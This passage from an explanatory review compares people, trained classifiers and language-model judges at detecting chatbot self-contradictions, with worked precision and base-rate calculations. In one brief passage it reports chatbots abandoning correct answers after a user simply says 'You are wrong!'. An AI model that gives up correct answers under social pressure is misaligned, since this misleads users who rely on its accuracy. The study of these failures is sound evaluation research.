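DECODE's verifiers had to check only the last utterance, and Sato and colleagues' annotators had to compare a reply with only one earlier statement. The annotators' task resembles the direct questions in Singer and colleagues' third experiment, where the disadvantage for inconsistent details disappeared. Frick and Schüler's readers had to judge every sentence in stories that averaged more than 15 sentences, without knowing which one mattered.

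DECODE's contradictions were also easier to see, because its writers were trying to produce something that other people would recognise as a contradiction. The psychologists wanted sentences that sounded natural in context, and often chose conflicting details that were closely related, such as chess and a card game. Chatbot contradictions aren't written for either purpose, but they can sound as natural as the psychologists' sentences, like the reply about enjoying the cold rain.

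The experiments support part of the claim that people detect contradictions quickly. People can react to a clash with earlier text within about half a second, even when nobody has asked them to look for one. They can also judge a contradiction well when someone points them to the right sentence and the conflict is plain. But the experiments don't show that people reliably identify contradictions as they read. The studies that found fast reactions never asked people to report contradictions, and when researchers did ask, people often missed a third or more of them.

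How well people do compared with detectors therefore depends on the task. People might do better than most of the detectors described so far when they check a single reply against a single earlier statement, but they will probably miss many contradictions when they have to read whole conversations and find them unaided. A detector that checks every utterance is doing this second, harder task.

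## Detection in ordinary conversations with chatbots

Nie and colleagues also tested their detectors on this harder task. They ran each detector on everything the chatbots had written in the 764 conversations from which they drew their balanced test. The conversations contain 8,933 utterances, of which 381 are contradictions.

The best detector was the pairwise one trained on DECODE. Its recall was 74.28%, its precision 23.94% and its F1 36.21%. These percentages give approximate counts:

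- Contradictions found: 0.7428 × 381 = 283
- Utterances flagged: 283 / 0.2394 = 1,182
- False alarms: 1,182 − 283 = 899

The detector missed 98 contradictions and raised about three false alarms for each one it found. The whole-history detector with the same training data found only half of the contradictions, and 17% of its flags were correct.

### Why the balanced test looked better

The paper does not give a false-alarm rate, but its other figures suggest that the best detector wrongly flagged about 19% of the chatbot utterances that were not contradictions. Nie and colleagues report that this detector flagged 1,182 of the chatbots' utterances, or 22.9%, so the chatbots seem to have written about 5,160. The same calculation for two other detectors gives almost exactly the same total. If that total is right, 7.4% of the chatbots' utterances were contradictions, and the 19% comes from dividing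 the 899 wrong flags by the rest. The paper's full set of 8,933 utterances seems to include what people wrote too, so dividing 899 by the 8,552 in that set that were not contradictions gives a lower figure, 10.5%.

On the balanced test, the same detector seems to have wrongly flagged only about 5% of the consistent dialogues, based on its accuracy of 84.7% and assuming it also caught 74% of the contradictions. These consistent dialogues were easier to classify because many were very short and three annotators had checked each one.

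The full conversations include borderline utterances that only one or two annotators called contradictory. Nie and colleagues seem to have counted these as consistent, since the detector's recall on the 381 contradictions matches the share it flagged of the utterances that all annotators called contradictory. The detector also flagged nearly half of the borderline utterances, so some of its 899 false alarms may be contradictions that many readers would recognise.

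The share of the detector's flags that were correct (its precision) fell from about 94% on the balanced test to 24% in ordinary conversations, because contradictions were rarer and the false-alarm rate was higher. With contradictions at 7.4% and the false-alarm rate still at 5%, precision would have been about 55%. The higher false-alarm rate accounts for the rest of the drop.

The detector flagged only 5.5% of the utterances that people wrote in these conversations. The rate for chatbots must be higher partly because they contradict themselves more often, but real contradictions can't account for most of the flags on chatbot text, so something else about how these chatbots wrote also triggered the detector.

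### How the base rate determines precision

Precision depends on three quantities: the base rate b, the recall r and the false-alarm rate f.

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all utterances that the detector flags correctly. The denominator adds the share that it flags wrongly. When contradictions are rare, b is small and 1 − b is close to 1, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more wrong flags than right ones.

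The table applies the formula to 1,000 chatbot utterances, using the detector's recall of 74.3% and its estimated false-alarm rate of 18.8%.

| Base rate | Contradictions | Found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 371 | 94 | 80% | 77% |
| 4% | 40 | 30 | 180 | 14% | 24% |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 186 | 4% | 7% |

In all three rows, the detector flags contradictions about four times as often as consistent utterances (74.3% against 18.8%), so a flag multiplies the odds of a contradiction by about four. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to about 4:99, so a flagged utterance is still probably consistent.

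A detector with this recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.75%, or 25 times lower, for half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 1%. If chatbots become more consistent, detectors will have to improve to keep the same precision.

Some measures don't reflect this problem. Nie and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 87.16%, which means that the detector has about an 87% chance of scoring a randomly chosen contradiction higher than a randomly chosen consistent utterance. That figure doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but a user can't work out from it how many flags will be wrong.

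### ABC-Eval

For their labelling scheme, ABC-Eval, Finch and colleagues at Emory University asked 46 students to chat with four chatbots about anything they liked, without telling them to provoke contradictions. They gathered 100 conversations with each chatbot, averaging 30 turns, or about 15 chatbot replies.

The chatbots were among the best available to researchers in late 2021. BlenderBot 2 and BART-FiD-RAG were language models, and BART-FiD-RAG looked up information before replying. Emora had won a competition for social chatbots. Blender-Decode was an earlier BlenderBot that used a classifier trained on DECODE to choose its least contradictory reply.

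In a pilot conversation, BlenderBot 2 told a churchgoing user, "I haven't been to church in a long time." In its next reply, it said it didn't think it had ever been to a church service. Nobody had been trying to make it contradict itself.

Professional annotators labelled every chatbot reply. They first practised on three conversations that the researchers had written to include difficult cases, and received an explanation of each mistake. They qualified only if they made mistakes on fewer than three replies in the last practice conversation. The researchers also tried workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform that supplied DECODE's annotators, but few passed.

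The annotators found self-contradictions in about 5% of replies. At that rate, a conversation with 15 replies has about a 54% chance of containing at least one, if contradictions are spread evenly. Five of the six pairs of the four chatbots differed significantly in how often they contradicted themselves, even when the researchers used only 32 conversations per chatbot. With so few conversations, a difference usually has to be two or three percentage points to be significant, so the 5% average is a poor estimate for any one of these chatbots.

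Getting annotators to agree took several attempts. In the first pilot, Krippendorff's alpha across all the labels was only 0.18. Annotators said they had too many labels to keep track of, so the researchers split the work into smaller tasks, and alpha rose to 0.49. Part of that rise came from using more graduate students. Among graduate students alone, alpha rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

### People and detectors on the same replies

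A second annotator independently labelled some of the conversations. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, Finch, Paek and Choi (2023) compared detectors with people on 108 of these conversations, which contained 1,634 chatbot replies. Unlike DECODE's test, theirs kept the replies that people disagreed about.

The two detectors were the RoBERTa classifier trained on DECODE and GPT-3.5, the language model then behind ChatGPT. For each reply, GPT-3.5 was given the conversation so far and a definition of self-contradiction, and was told to explain its reasoning before answering yes or no. The researchers had tried asking it to label a whole conversation at once, but it tended to focus on only some of the replies. Adding the examples written for human annotators made its answers worse.

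The researchers scored each detector against each of the two annotators and averaged the results. They scored human readers by comparing the two annotators with each other. The table also includes an imaginary detector that never flags anything. The second annotator's precision and recall, and all the figures in the last row, are calculated from the published results.

| | Replies flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
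|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE classifier | 215 | 22.8% | 49.1% | 31.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 250 | 14.6% | 35.9% | 20.7% | 83.0% |
| Second annotator | 101 | 44% | 44% | 44.3% | 93.1% |
| Never flags | 0 | – | 0% | 0% | 93.8% |

People scored higher than both detectors on F1 and accuracy. But any given annotator flagged only about 6% of the replies, so a hypothetical detector that never flags a reply would be more accurate than even people.

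The low F1 for people shows that the two annotators often flagged different replies. An accuracy of 93.1% means that they disagreed about roughly 113 of the 1,634 replies. Combined with an F1 of 44.3%, this implies that both flagged only about 45. They agreed on fewer than three in ten of the replies that at least one of them thought contradictory.

The Emory annotators' chance-corrected agreement works out to about 0.41. DECODE's verifiers and the annotators who judged the replies Sato and colleagues collected had almost the same agreement, despite less demanding training. Better training may have reduced careless mistakes, but it didn't produce a shared view of what counts as a contradiction.

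In these conversations, the DECODE classifier caught slightly more of the contradictions flagged by one annotator than a second annotator did (49% against 44%). People still did better overall, mainly because they raised far fewer false alarms. Of the replies that one annotator considered consistent, the classifier flagged about 11% and GPT-3.5 about 14%, while the second annotator flagged under 4%.

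The classifier was also at a disadvantage with Blender-Decode, which had already used a similar classifier to avoid contradictory replies. The contradictions that remained in its conversations were probably hard for such a classifier to detect.

Even a perfect detector would score below 100% against these annotators, because they make mistakes. Suppose that each annotator catches 80% of the real contradictions and that their mistakes are independent. The counts above would then imply about 68 real contradictions and a human false-alarm rate of 3%. A detector that found exactly those 68 would have an F1 of about 64% against either annotator. Assuming a catch rate of 70% or 90% instead changes this by just a couple of points. The classifier's 31% and the second annotator's 44% are both well below that score.

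Ebubechukwu, Takeuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Dialogue You Can Trust*, later ran GPT-4o on the same 108 conversations and found its accuracy on self-contradictions nearly equal to people's. But they counted GPT-4o's answer as correct whenever the two annotators disagreed. Under that rule, a detector that never flagged anything would be wrong only on the 45 or so replies that both annotators flagged, so its accuracy would be about 97%. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o could find contradictions as well as a person.

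### Where GPT-3.5 went wrong

To see why GPT-3.5 made mistakes, Finch and colleagues read its explanations in cases where it disagreed with human annotators. They read 40 cases for each of nine kinds of behaviour, including self-contradiction, repetition and lack of empathy. The percentages below cover all nine, so they don't show how common each mistake was for self-contradiction alone.

In 14% of the disagreements, GPT-3.5 lost track of something in the conversation. In one case, a user said they had a younger brother, and the chatbot later asked, "Are you older than your brother?" When GPT-3.5 had to decide whether the question was repetitive, it answered that nobody had yet said who was older. This mistake was about repetition, but a detector that overlooks an earlier statement will also miss any contradiction of it.

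Confusing the speakers accounted for 4%. In one case, a user said that their area was reopening after the pandemic, and the chatbot asked when the pandemic would be completely over. GPT-3.5 attributed the user's statement to the chatbot and flagged the question as a self-contradiction. A pairwise detector that reads only the chatbot's own utterances can't make this mistake.

Another 4% involved misjudging whether two things could both be true. In one conversation, a chatbot wrote that it had not heard of the musician Doja Cat and asked whether she had any albums. When the user recommended *Planet Her*, the chatbot replied that the album was amazing and had a distinct sound. GPT-3.5 labeled the replies as consistent, on the grounds that the chatbot was just giving a positive opinion. But someone who has never heard of a musician can't already have an opinion of her album.

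The largest category, at 23%, was a lack of everyday knowledge. For example, GPT-3.5 flagged no problem when a chatbot told a user to have a wonderful trip right after the user said they had no trip planned.

Finch and colleagues suggest comparing a reply with each earlier part of the conversation separately, much as a pairwise detector does, so that a language model has less to keep track of. This should help with earlier statements the model would otherwise miss, but it wouldn't supply the knowledge needed to recognize a conflict. The analysis is also limited because a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. In 2% of the disagreements, the explanation didn't match the decision.

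GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models. The low base rate and the disagreement between annotators would affect any detector.

### How often newer chatbots contradict themselves

The Emory rate of 5% comes from chatbots built in 2021 or earlier. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) found a lower rate in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. They examined 400 real conversations from 2023 between users and 25 language models, looking for hallucinations, which they defined as anything false or in conflict with the user's request or the context. Of the 800 replies, 251 contained a hallucination, but only nine (1.1%) conflicted with the context.

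With only nine conflicts, the true rate for similar conversations could plausibly be between 0.6% and 2.1%. The category is also broader than self-contradiction, since it includes conflicts within a single reply, such as a calculation that goes wrong halfway through. But every conversation had only two replies, and the first had no earlier reply to contradict. If all nine conflicts were in second replies, the rate for those would be 2.3%. Longer conversations give a chatbot more to contradict, and the researchers excluded conversations about stories, where keeping track of details matters.

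In *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025), language models played the users in nearly 36,000 conversations with eight openly available chatbots, and GPT-4.1 then labeled the problems. Its "incoherent" label covers both self-contradictions and statements that don't follow from the conversation. The most persistent problem for the stronger chatbots was false information, which GPT-4.1 found in 2.7% of the best chatbot's conversations. This suggests that incoherence was also uncommon, at least in the best models. The researchers warn that such labels probably overestimate how common problems are. In their tests, people identified incoherence better than the best language model did.

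Conversations between people also contain inconsistencies. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), a language model gave these conversations an average score of 5.2 out of 10 for consistency.

The newest chatbots can still reverse themselves under pressure. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its 131 correct answers after a user replied "You are wrong!", while GPT-5.2 abandoned 30 of 133 and Gemini 3 Pro 14 of 169. *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025), which covers 1,180 conversations, found that search-enabled language models also changed their positions when the user framed questions differently.

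These reversals don't show how often chatbots contradict themselves in ordinary use. The user provoked them, and a reply that calls the first answer mistaken openly marks the change, even if the first answer was right. Models that differ greatly under pressure also may not differ greatly in how often they contradict their earlier replies unprompted.

None of these studies measures how often the chatbots of 2025 and 2026 contradict themselves unprompted in long, ordinary conversations. If the rate is now around 1%, measuring it will be hard for people as well as for detectors. An annotator who caught 80% of contradictions and wrongly flagged 3% of consistent replies would flag about 3.8% of all replies, nearly four times the true rate, and only about one flag in five would be correct. If two such annotators both had to flag a reply, and their mistakes were independent, about 88% of the flags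 would be correct. The estimated rate would then be about 0.7%, slightly too low because the pair would miss more than a third of the real contradictions.

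## Large language models as contradiction judges

Since GPT-3.5 was released, researchers have tested stronger language models as judges, usually without special training, just by giving them a conversation and written instructions. On short conversations, the best of these judges are much better than earlier detectors.

Lewis and colleagues had five language models directly judge 250 contradictory and 250 consistent replies. The replies came from Sato and colleagues' collection, in which eight older chatbots answered follow-up questions.

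| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2% | 63.6% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.8% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4% | 94.4% | 51.9% |

These percentages mean that GPT-5 found 217 of the 250 contradictions and wrongly flagged 20 of the 250 consistent replies. With 500 replies, its accuracy is uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

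Sato and colleagues trained a small detector on chatbot errors, and it averaged 75% on other replies from the same collection. GPT-4o did only slightly better than this much smaller model, while GPT-5 did far better than both.

Of the weaker judges, DeepSeek-V3 missed nearly half of the contradictions but was usually right when it flagged one, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged about 455 of the 500 replies. Llama's high recall is therefore very weak evidence that it can recognize contradictions.

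Small models had shown the same tendency a year earlier. *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 6,130 contradictory dialogues written by ChatGPT, each with an explanation of the conflict, and 6,257 consistent ones from two existing collections. Without further training, open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored between 33.6% and 64.1%. Llama-3-8B found 96% of the contradictions but also flagged about 92% of the consistent dialogues.

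After training on the dataset, the same kinds of model scored 95% to 97%. These scores have the same weakness as high scores on DECODE. ChatGPT wrote all the contradictory dialogues and none of the consistent ones, so a model could learn to tell them apart by style.

### Checking one claim at a time

Lewis and colleagues designed VISTA mainly to check whether chatbots stick to the documents they are given, but it can also look for contradictions. It uses a language model to work through a conversation one reply at a time:

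1. The model splits the reply into separate claims, using the conversation so far to work out what pronouns and incomplete sentences mean. It also writes out anything the reply takes for granted. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" becomes one claim about embroidery and another about what the speaker knew.
2. It checks each claim against a reference document and a list of claims from earlier replies, then marks the claim as verified or unverifiable.
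3. It sorts the unverifiable claims into contradicted claims, claims that lack evidence, opinions or personal experiences, and admissions of not knowing.
4. VISTA adds the verified claims and the opinions or personal experiences to the list for checking later replies. It leaves out the rest.

In the original version, the model receives the conversation only in the first step. This works badly for contradictions, because a model given only the claims that the chatbot's brother lives out of town and that he lives in the city can reasonably interpret them as being about two brothers.

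When Lewis and colleagues added the full conversation to the second and third steps, GPT-5's F1 rose from 24.9% to 86.1%, and the number of contradictions it found rose from 38 to 216 out of 250.

The list may have caused some of the original misses too. These conversations came with no reference document, so there was nothing to check a claim against, such as where somebody's brother lives. If GPT-5 labelled the claim as lacking evidence, VISTA left it off the list, and the list then held nothing for a later reply to contradict. A model that applied the labels strictly would leave the most claims off the list, which might explain why GPT-5 did so much worse than GPT-4o in the original version. Lewis and colleagues do not test this explanation.

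The table compares F1 scores for direct judging and three versions of VISTA.

| Model | Direct judging | Original VISTA | With conversation | With conversation, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1% | 24.9% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 72.7% | 82.0% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.0% | 34.6% | 72.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 60.6% | 74.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 1.6% | 42.7% | 19.1% |

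The list of earlier claims helped the weaker models most. Removing it lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by nearly 23 points but GPT-5's by only one. Weaker models seem to need help picking out the relevant earlier statements, which fits what Finch and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5's explanations.

GPT-5 did slightly better judging conversations directly than using VISTA, finding one more contradiction and raising 20 false alarms instead of 36. Splitting a conversation into claims gives a model less to keep track of, but each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. For a model that can already follow a short conversation, the extra steps may add more errors than they prevent.

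Splitting replies into claims may also help people agree. Three linguistics students labelled 888 claims from 227 replies for Lewis and colleagues, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.832. In earlier studies, annotators who judged whole replies for contradictions typically reached 0.4 to 0.5.

That comparison favours the claim-by-claim method. The figure covers only claims that the students had worded almost identically, and many of their decisions were about whether a document supported a claim. They labelled only eight of the 888 claims as contradicted, so the figure provides almost no evidence about agreement on contradictions.

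The students found contradictions in few conversations, even though the researchers had deliberately included 20 in which VISTA, running on DeepSeek-V3, had reported one. The students found no contradiction in at least 12 of those 20.

### Giving the judge a specific question

*MultiChallenge* (2025) tests how well chatbots handle long exchanges, and its grading method shows how much a judge benefits from knowing what to look for. One of its four categories, self-coherence, covers whether a chatbot's final reply fits with its earlier ones. According to Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* page, this includes not giving in whenever the user disagrees. A chatbot that openly abandons a correct answer could therefore fail, although an open change of mind is not a self-contradiction in the sense used here.

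The researchers first gave language models the whole conversation and asked them to grade the final reply. The models agreed with experienced human raters only 36% of the time. The researchers then had people write a yes-or-no question for each test item, such as whether any of the dessert recipes in the reply contained nuts. With these questions, agreement rose to 93%.

If the models and the raters were both giving pass-or-fail grades, 36% is worse than guessing. This may be because the researchers kept only items that at least three of six leading 2024 models had failed, so a model acting as judge would often have made the same mistake as the chatbot it was grading.

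The written questions remove most of the difficulty. The person who asked about nuts had already found the earlier remark that made nuts a problem, so the judge needs to read only the final reply. The 93% therefore measures how well language models check a reply against a specific requirement, which is much easier than finding a contradiction unaided. Singer and colleagues found that people also do better when they are asked direct questions instead of having to search for inconsistencies.

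Specific criteria also worked well for spoken conversations. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), six language models graded replies using criteria people wrote for each item. Their chance-corrected agreement with human graders ranged from 0.765 to 0.873 over 1,712 grades.

Chatbots have improved quickly on the original test. When the test came out, none of the leading models passed half of the items. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) reported a best score of 65.67% after revising 54 ambiguous items and switching to a judge that agreed with people more often. They still described self-coherence as "stubbornly difficult" for chatbots. By October 2026, Scale Labs listed GPT 6.1 Sol at 81.95% and Gemini 4 Argon at 78.70%.

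These are overall scores, so self-coherence may have improved more or less than the other three categories. They also measure how well chatbots avoid errors, which is a different skill from detecting them.

### Conflicts that depend on unstated expectations

Most of the contradictions GPT-5 found were between two statements about the same person or event. Language models do much worse when the conflict depends on something unstated.

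Wang and colleagues tested whether language models can detect implicit conflicts between a user's requests. For example, a user asks for help planning a trip for his wife and kids, then asks to add a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. He has not said that the kids will come to either, but the plan no longer looks suitable for a family. The benchmark has 300 conversations, and 127 of them end with an implicit conflict like this. The models had to label each final message as an implicit conflict, an explicit revision or normal dialogue.

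| Model | Implicit conflicts found |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained for the task | 84.1% |

GPT-5.5's 11% and GPT-5's 87% on chatbot contradictions come from different tasks, so the two scores are not directly comparable. A parent might well hire a babysitter and go to a jazz show, so a model could detect the possible problem and still classify the requests as compatible.

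For 60 of the conflicts, Wang and colleagues also had the models reply to the user, then used another language model to check whether each reply recognised the conflict. GPT-5.5 recognised it in 30% of its replies but chose the label "implicit conflict" for only 12% of the same conversations. This suggests that its low score partly reflects how it applied the label.

The improvement in Qwen3.5-4B is further evidence of this. Training on 2,487 artificial examples raised its recall from about 13% to 84%, a higher recall than any of the much larger models achieved without this training. The examples probably taught the model how the researchers distinguish a conflict from an ordinary new request, as well as how to spot a conflict.

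Models also seem to overlook many of these conflicts. Wang and colleagues compared the models' explanations with those of human annotators and found that the models often did not mention the conflicting requirements. On average, the 16 models recognised the conflict in 20% of their replies to users, and the best model did so in 32%.

A model can likewise ignore a contradiction when its task is to answer some other question. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open models simple logic puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the rules are "if A then B, if B then C", and so on up to F. The model is told that A is true and C is false, and has to say whether F is true. Since A is true, the rules imply that C is also true, so the puzzle contradicts itself. The researchers counted only "Indeterminate" as correct.

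Seven models trained to follow instructions got almost none of the inconsistent puzzles right, usually answering "True". Nine models trained to reason before answering scored between 7.5% and 72.5% on them. Most of the 16 models had no trouble with consistent puzzles, even those with 128 rules in a row.

The scoring is debatable because the prompt listed "Indeterminate" as an answer without instructing models to choose it when the rules conflict. In classical logic, anything follows from contradictory statements, so "True" is a defensible answer. The models were also fairly small, and the puzzles were not conversations. The study is better evidence that models often don't point out a contradiction unprompted than that they can't find one when asked.

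### Longer conversations

Lewis and colleagues used replies from short excerpts, in which the earlier statement was only a few utterances away. In a real conversation, a judge may have to search dozens of utterances to find the relevant one.

Shil and Samui (2026) argue in *SKG-Eval* that judges struggle with long conversations because they have to track everything implicitly. Their alternative turns each reply into triples, much as Dialogue NLI did with persona sentences, and stores them in a graph. A language model extracts the triples, but fixed rules decide whether two of them conflict.

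In the main example, a chatbot says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and later says that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The system identifies skipping breakfast as the subject of both statements and matches their objects as nearly the same in meaning. Because only the later statement contains a negation, one rule flags a contradiction with a confidence of 0.95. Other rules look for opposites, such as "increases" and "decreases", and for changed numbers. The system ignores earlier statements that the user has asked to revise.

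Shil and Samui report an average F1 of 79.8% for their system on test conversations with deliberately added problems. GPT-4o scored 60.4% with the conversation history and 47.8% without it. It did especially poorly on changed numbers, scoring 47% even with the history.

The test had only six conversations, each of which Shil and Samui built around a problem their system was designed to handle. GPT-4o was also an old model by then. The scores confirm that a judge does better when it has the conversation history, but they are weak evidence that fixed rules beat a current language model.

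The rules can also raise false alarms. In the same breakfast conversation, the chatbot says that carbohydrates are the body's preferred fuel, which contradicts nothing. The system gives this remark a consistency score of 0.55, which counts as a failure because it is below 0.60.

Shil and Samui also compared automatic scores with human ratings of whole conversations, and reported that the other judges agreed less with people as conversations got longer. Those ratings covered overall quality, so the drop in agreement may have had little to do with contradictions.

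Irrelevant text can worsen a model's performance even in fairly short conversations. Wang and colleagues trained their small model on three versions of the same conversations, with the chatbot's replies complete, shortened to their beginnings and endings, or removed. The shortened version worked best. F1 was 0.5 to 2.6 points lower with complete replies, depending on the training method, and about two points lower with no replies. The conversations averaged only three exchanges but often included long replies.

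Detectors are hard to test on longer conversations because contradictions are rare. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, five annotators and the language model o4-mini looked for several kinds of problem in 36 conversations totaling 1,080 turns, and found only about half a dozen logical contradictions. The correlations among the annotators and between the annotators and o4-mini were weak, both 0.21 or less, but neither figure is reliable with so few cases.

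### Models judging their own text

A chatbot could check its own replies for contradictions, which would be cheaper than having people do it. According to Wang and colleagues, Mündler and colleagues studied this kind of approach in 2024, using prompts to detect and reduce self-contradictions in text that language models had generated.

A model may miss its own mistakes, because if it failed to connect two statements when it wrote a reply, it may fail again when it checks the reply. Models may also rate their own writing too favourably. To avoid this, *Audio MultiChallenge* did not use a model as a grader if it was also being tested and could accept text prompts.

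One experiment in *RankJudge* tests how judges handle conversations they generated themselves. The researchers had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about the same document and plant a single flaw in one conversation in each pair. The flaw could be a self-contradiction or one of six other problems, such as an invented answer or a forgotten instruction. To get credit, a judge had to choose the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. After several rounds of filtering, 652 pairs remained.

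Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among 21 judges, and GPT-5.5 ranked second. When the researchers generated new conversations with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first.

The researchers call this a self-preference bias, but both conversations in each pair came from the same model, so the judges weren't choosing between their own writing and another model's. A model may instead be good at recognising the kinds of flaw it would plant. GPT-5.5 had also checked the original conversations, so a flaw it couldn't recognise was less likely to stay in the test.

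The advantage may disappear when the errors are accidental. A model that plants a contradiction has information about which statements conflict, but a chatbot usually contradicts itself in conversation because it has failed to keep track of something. *RankJudge* combines all seven flaws in its rankings, so they don't measure how well any model finds self-contradictions in particular.

### Comparing the best judges with people

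Lewis and colleagues report no human score for their 500 replies, but we can roughly estimate human performance from the votes that Sato and colleagues collected. Three annotators judged each of about 34,800 replies, so we can score each annotator against the other two whenever those two agree.

| Votes for contradiction | Replies (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Three | 5,330 |
| Two | 5,170 |
| One | 7,030 |
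| None | 17,270 |

When all three annotators voted for a contradiction, each of them matched the other two. When only two did, the third missed a contradiction that the others had seen. The share of contradictions found is therefore:

(3 × 5,330) / (3 × 5,330 + 5,170) = 76%

A lone vote for a contradiction counts as a false alarm, because the other two annotators considered the reply consistent. The false-alarm rate is:

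7,030 / (3 × 17,270 + 7,030) = 12%

On a balanced test, this gives an accuracy of about 82%. GPT-5 did better on all three measures, with a recall of 87%, a false-alarm rate of 8% and an accuracy of 89%.

The two tests differ slightly. GPT-5's sample left out replies with only one vote, which made it easier, but included contradictions on which the annotators had split two to one, which made it harder. Adjusting for both differences lowers the estimate for a new annotator only a little, to about 80%.

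GPT-5 therefore probably matches or beats a typical paid annotator on these short conversations. A careful reader with more time might still do better, and so might the majority vote of a large panel. The comparison also leaves out the part of the task that people find hardest, because nobody had to read a long conversation or search for the reply in question.

Some of GPT-5's 53 errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examined this problem in tests of whether summaries contain unsupported claims. Two language models agreed with each other but not with the original human label on roughly 9% of the items. When people judged some of the disputed items again, the models' accuracy rose.

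Other errors probably come from replies on which people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated the quality of each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. On the turns with full agreement, a language model giving yes-or-no ratings matched people 93% of the time, and its performance fell as human agreement fell. A stronger model can't remove such errors in judging contradictions, because a reply such as the one about the second job interview may have no single correct label.

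Stronger models have largely overcome two problems that held back earlier detectors. GPT-5 was not fine-tuned on DECODE's contradictions, so it didn't depend on the shortcuts that made DECODE-trained detectors look better than they were. It could also use the whole conversation to interpret a short or incomplete reply, whereas Jin and colleagues needed a separate rewriting model for this. Models still have difficulty with conflicts that depend on unstated expectations, and they often fail to mention a contradiction unless someone asks about it.

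False alarms also remain a problem when contradictions are rare. If GPT-5 kept the same recall and false-alarm rate in conversations where 5% of replies were contradictions, only about 36% of its flags would be correct, falling to about 10% if 1% of replies were contradictions. Its real false-alarm rate could be lower, because Sato and colleagues selected replies that an earlier detector had flagged as contradictory, or higher, because the sample left out the borderline replies.

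The best model judges are therefore no longer "far below human accuracy" on short conversations. On longer conversations, the evidence still favours people, but it is older and comes from the Emory comparison with GPT-3.5 and from Mendonça and colleagues. None of the later tests described here compares a current model with new human readers on complete, unselected conversations.

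## What detector errors do to efforts to measure and improve consistency

Researchers want contradiction detectors for three purposes: ranking chatbots by how often they contradict themselves, filtering out contradictory replies before the user sees them, and training chatbots to be more consistent. Missed contradictions and false alarms cause different problems for each purpose, so a detector can be good enough for one and useless for another.

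### Ranking chatbots

Nie and colleagues checked whether their best DECODE detector could rank the research chatbots in their study. For each chatbot, they compared the detector's average score for its utterances with the share of utterances that people had marked as contradictory. The correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship in which both measures rose together.

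Only about one in four of this detector's flags was correct in the same conversations. It can still rank chatbots, because a ranking depends on averages over many replies. Suppose the detector catches 74% of contradictions and wrongly flags 10% of consistent replies, whichever chatbot wrote them. If one chatbot contradicts itself in 4% of 1,000 replies, the detector raises 30 correct flags and 96 false alarms. If another does so in 12% of 1,000 replies, the detector raises 89 correct flags and 88 false alarms. The number of false alarms hardly changes, so the less consistent chatbot gets more flags in total (177 against 126).

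The chatbots in the study differed a lot in consistency, which made them easier to rank. People found contradictions in about 4% of the most consistent chatbot's utterances and 12% of the least consistent one's. A correlation over that range doesn't show that the detector could distinguish chatbots with rates of 4% and 5%. But some chatbots contributed as few as 180 utterances, so the human rates were uncertain by several percentage points, which may have lowered the correlation.

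The detector's scores are also unreliable estimates of the actual rate of contradiction. Its average score ranged from about 0.15 to 0.5, several times higher than the share of utterances that people considered contradictory.

### Measuring an improvement

False alarms do more harm when researchers want to know how much a chatbot has improved. Suppose a new version of a chatbot contradicts itself in 2% of replies instead of 4%, and the detector's error rates stay the same.

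| True rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 12.6% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 9.8% | 11.3% |

The chatbot has halved its contradictions, but the measured rate has fallen by only a tenth. At the assumed false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector would flag 10% of replies even from a chatbot that never contradicted itself. That rate is near the lower of the two estimates for the DECODE detector in ordinary conversations. At the higher estimate of 19%, the measured rate would fall by about a twentieth.

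Such a small drop is also hard to tell from chance. Researchers would need about 10,000 replies from each version of the chatbot to have an 80% chance of finding the drop statistically significant. With a perfect detector, they would need about 1,100.

If the detector's error rates are known, a simple formula recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

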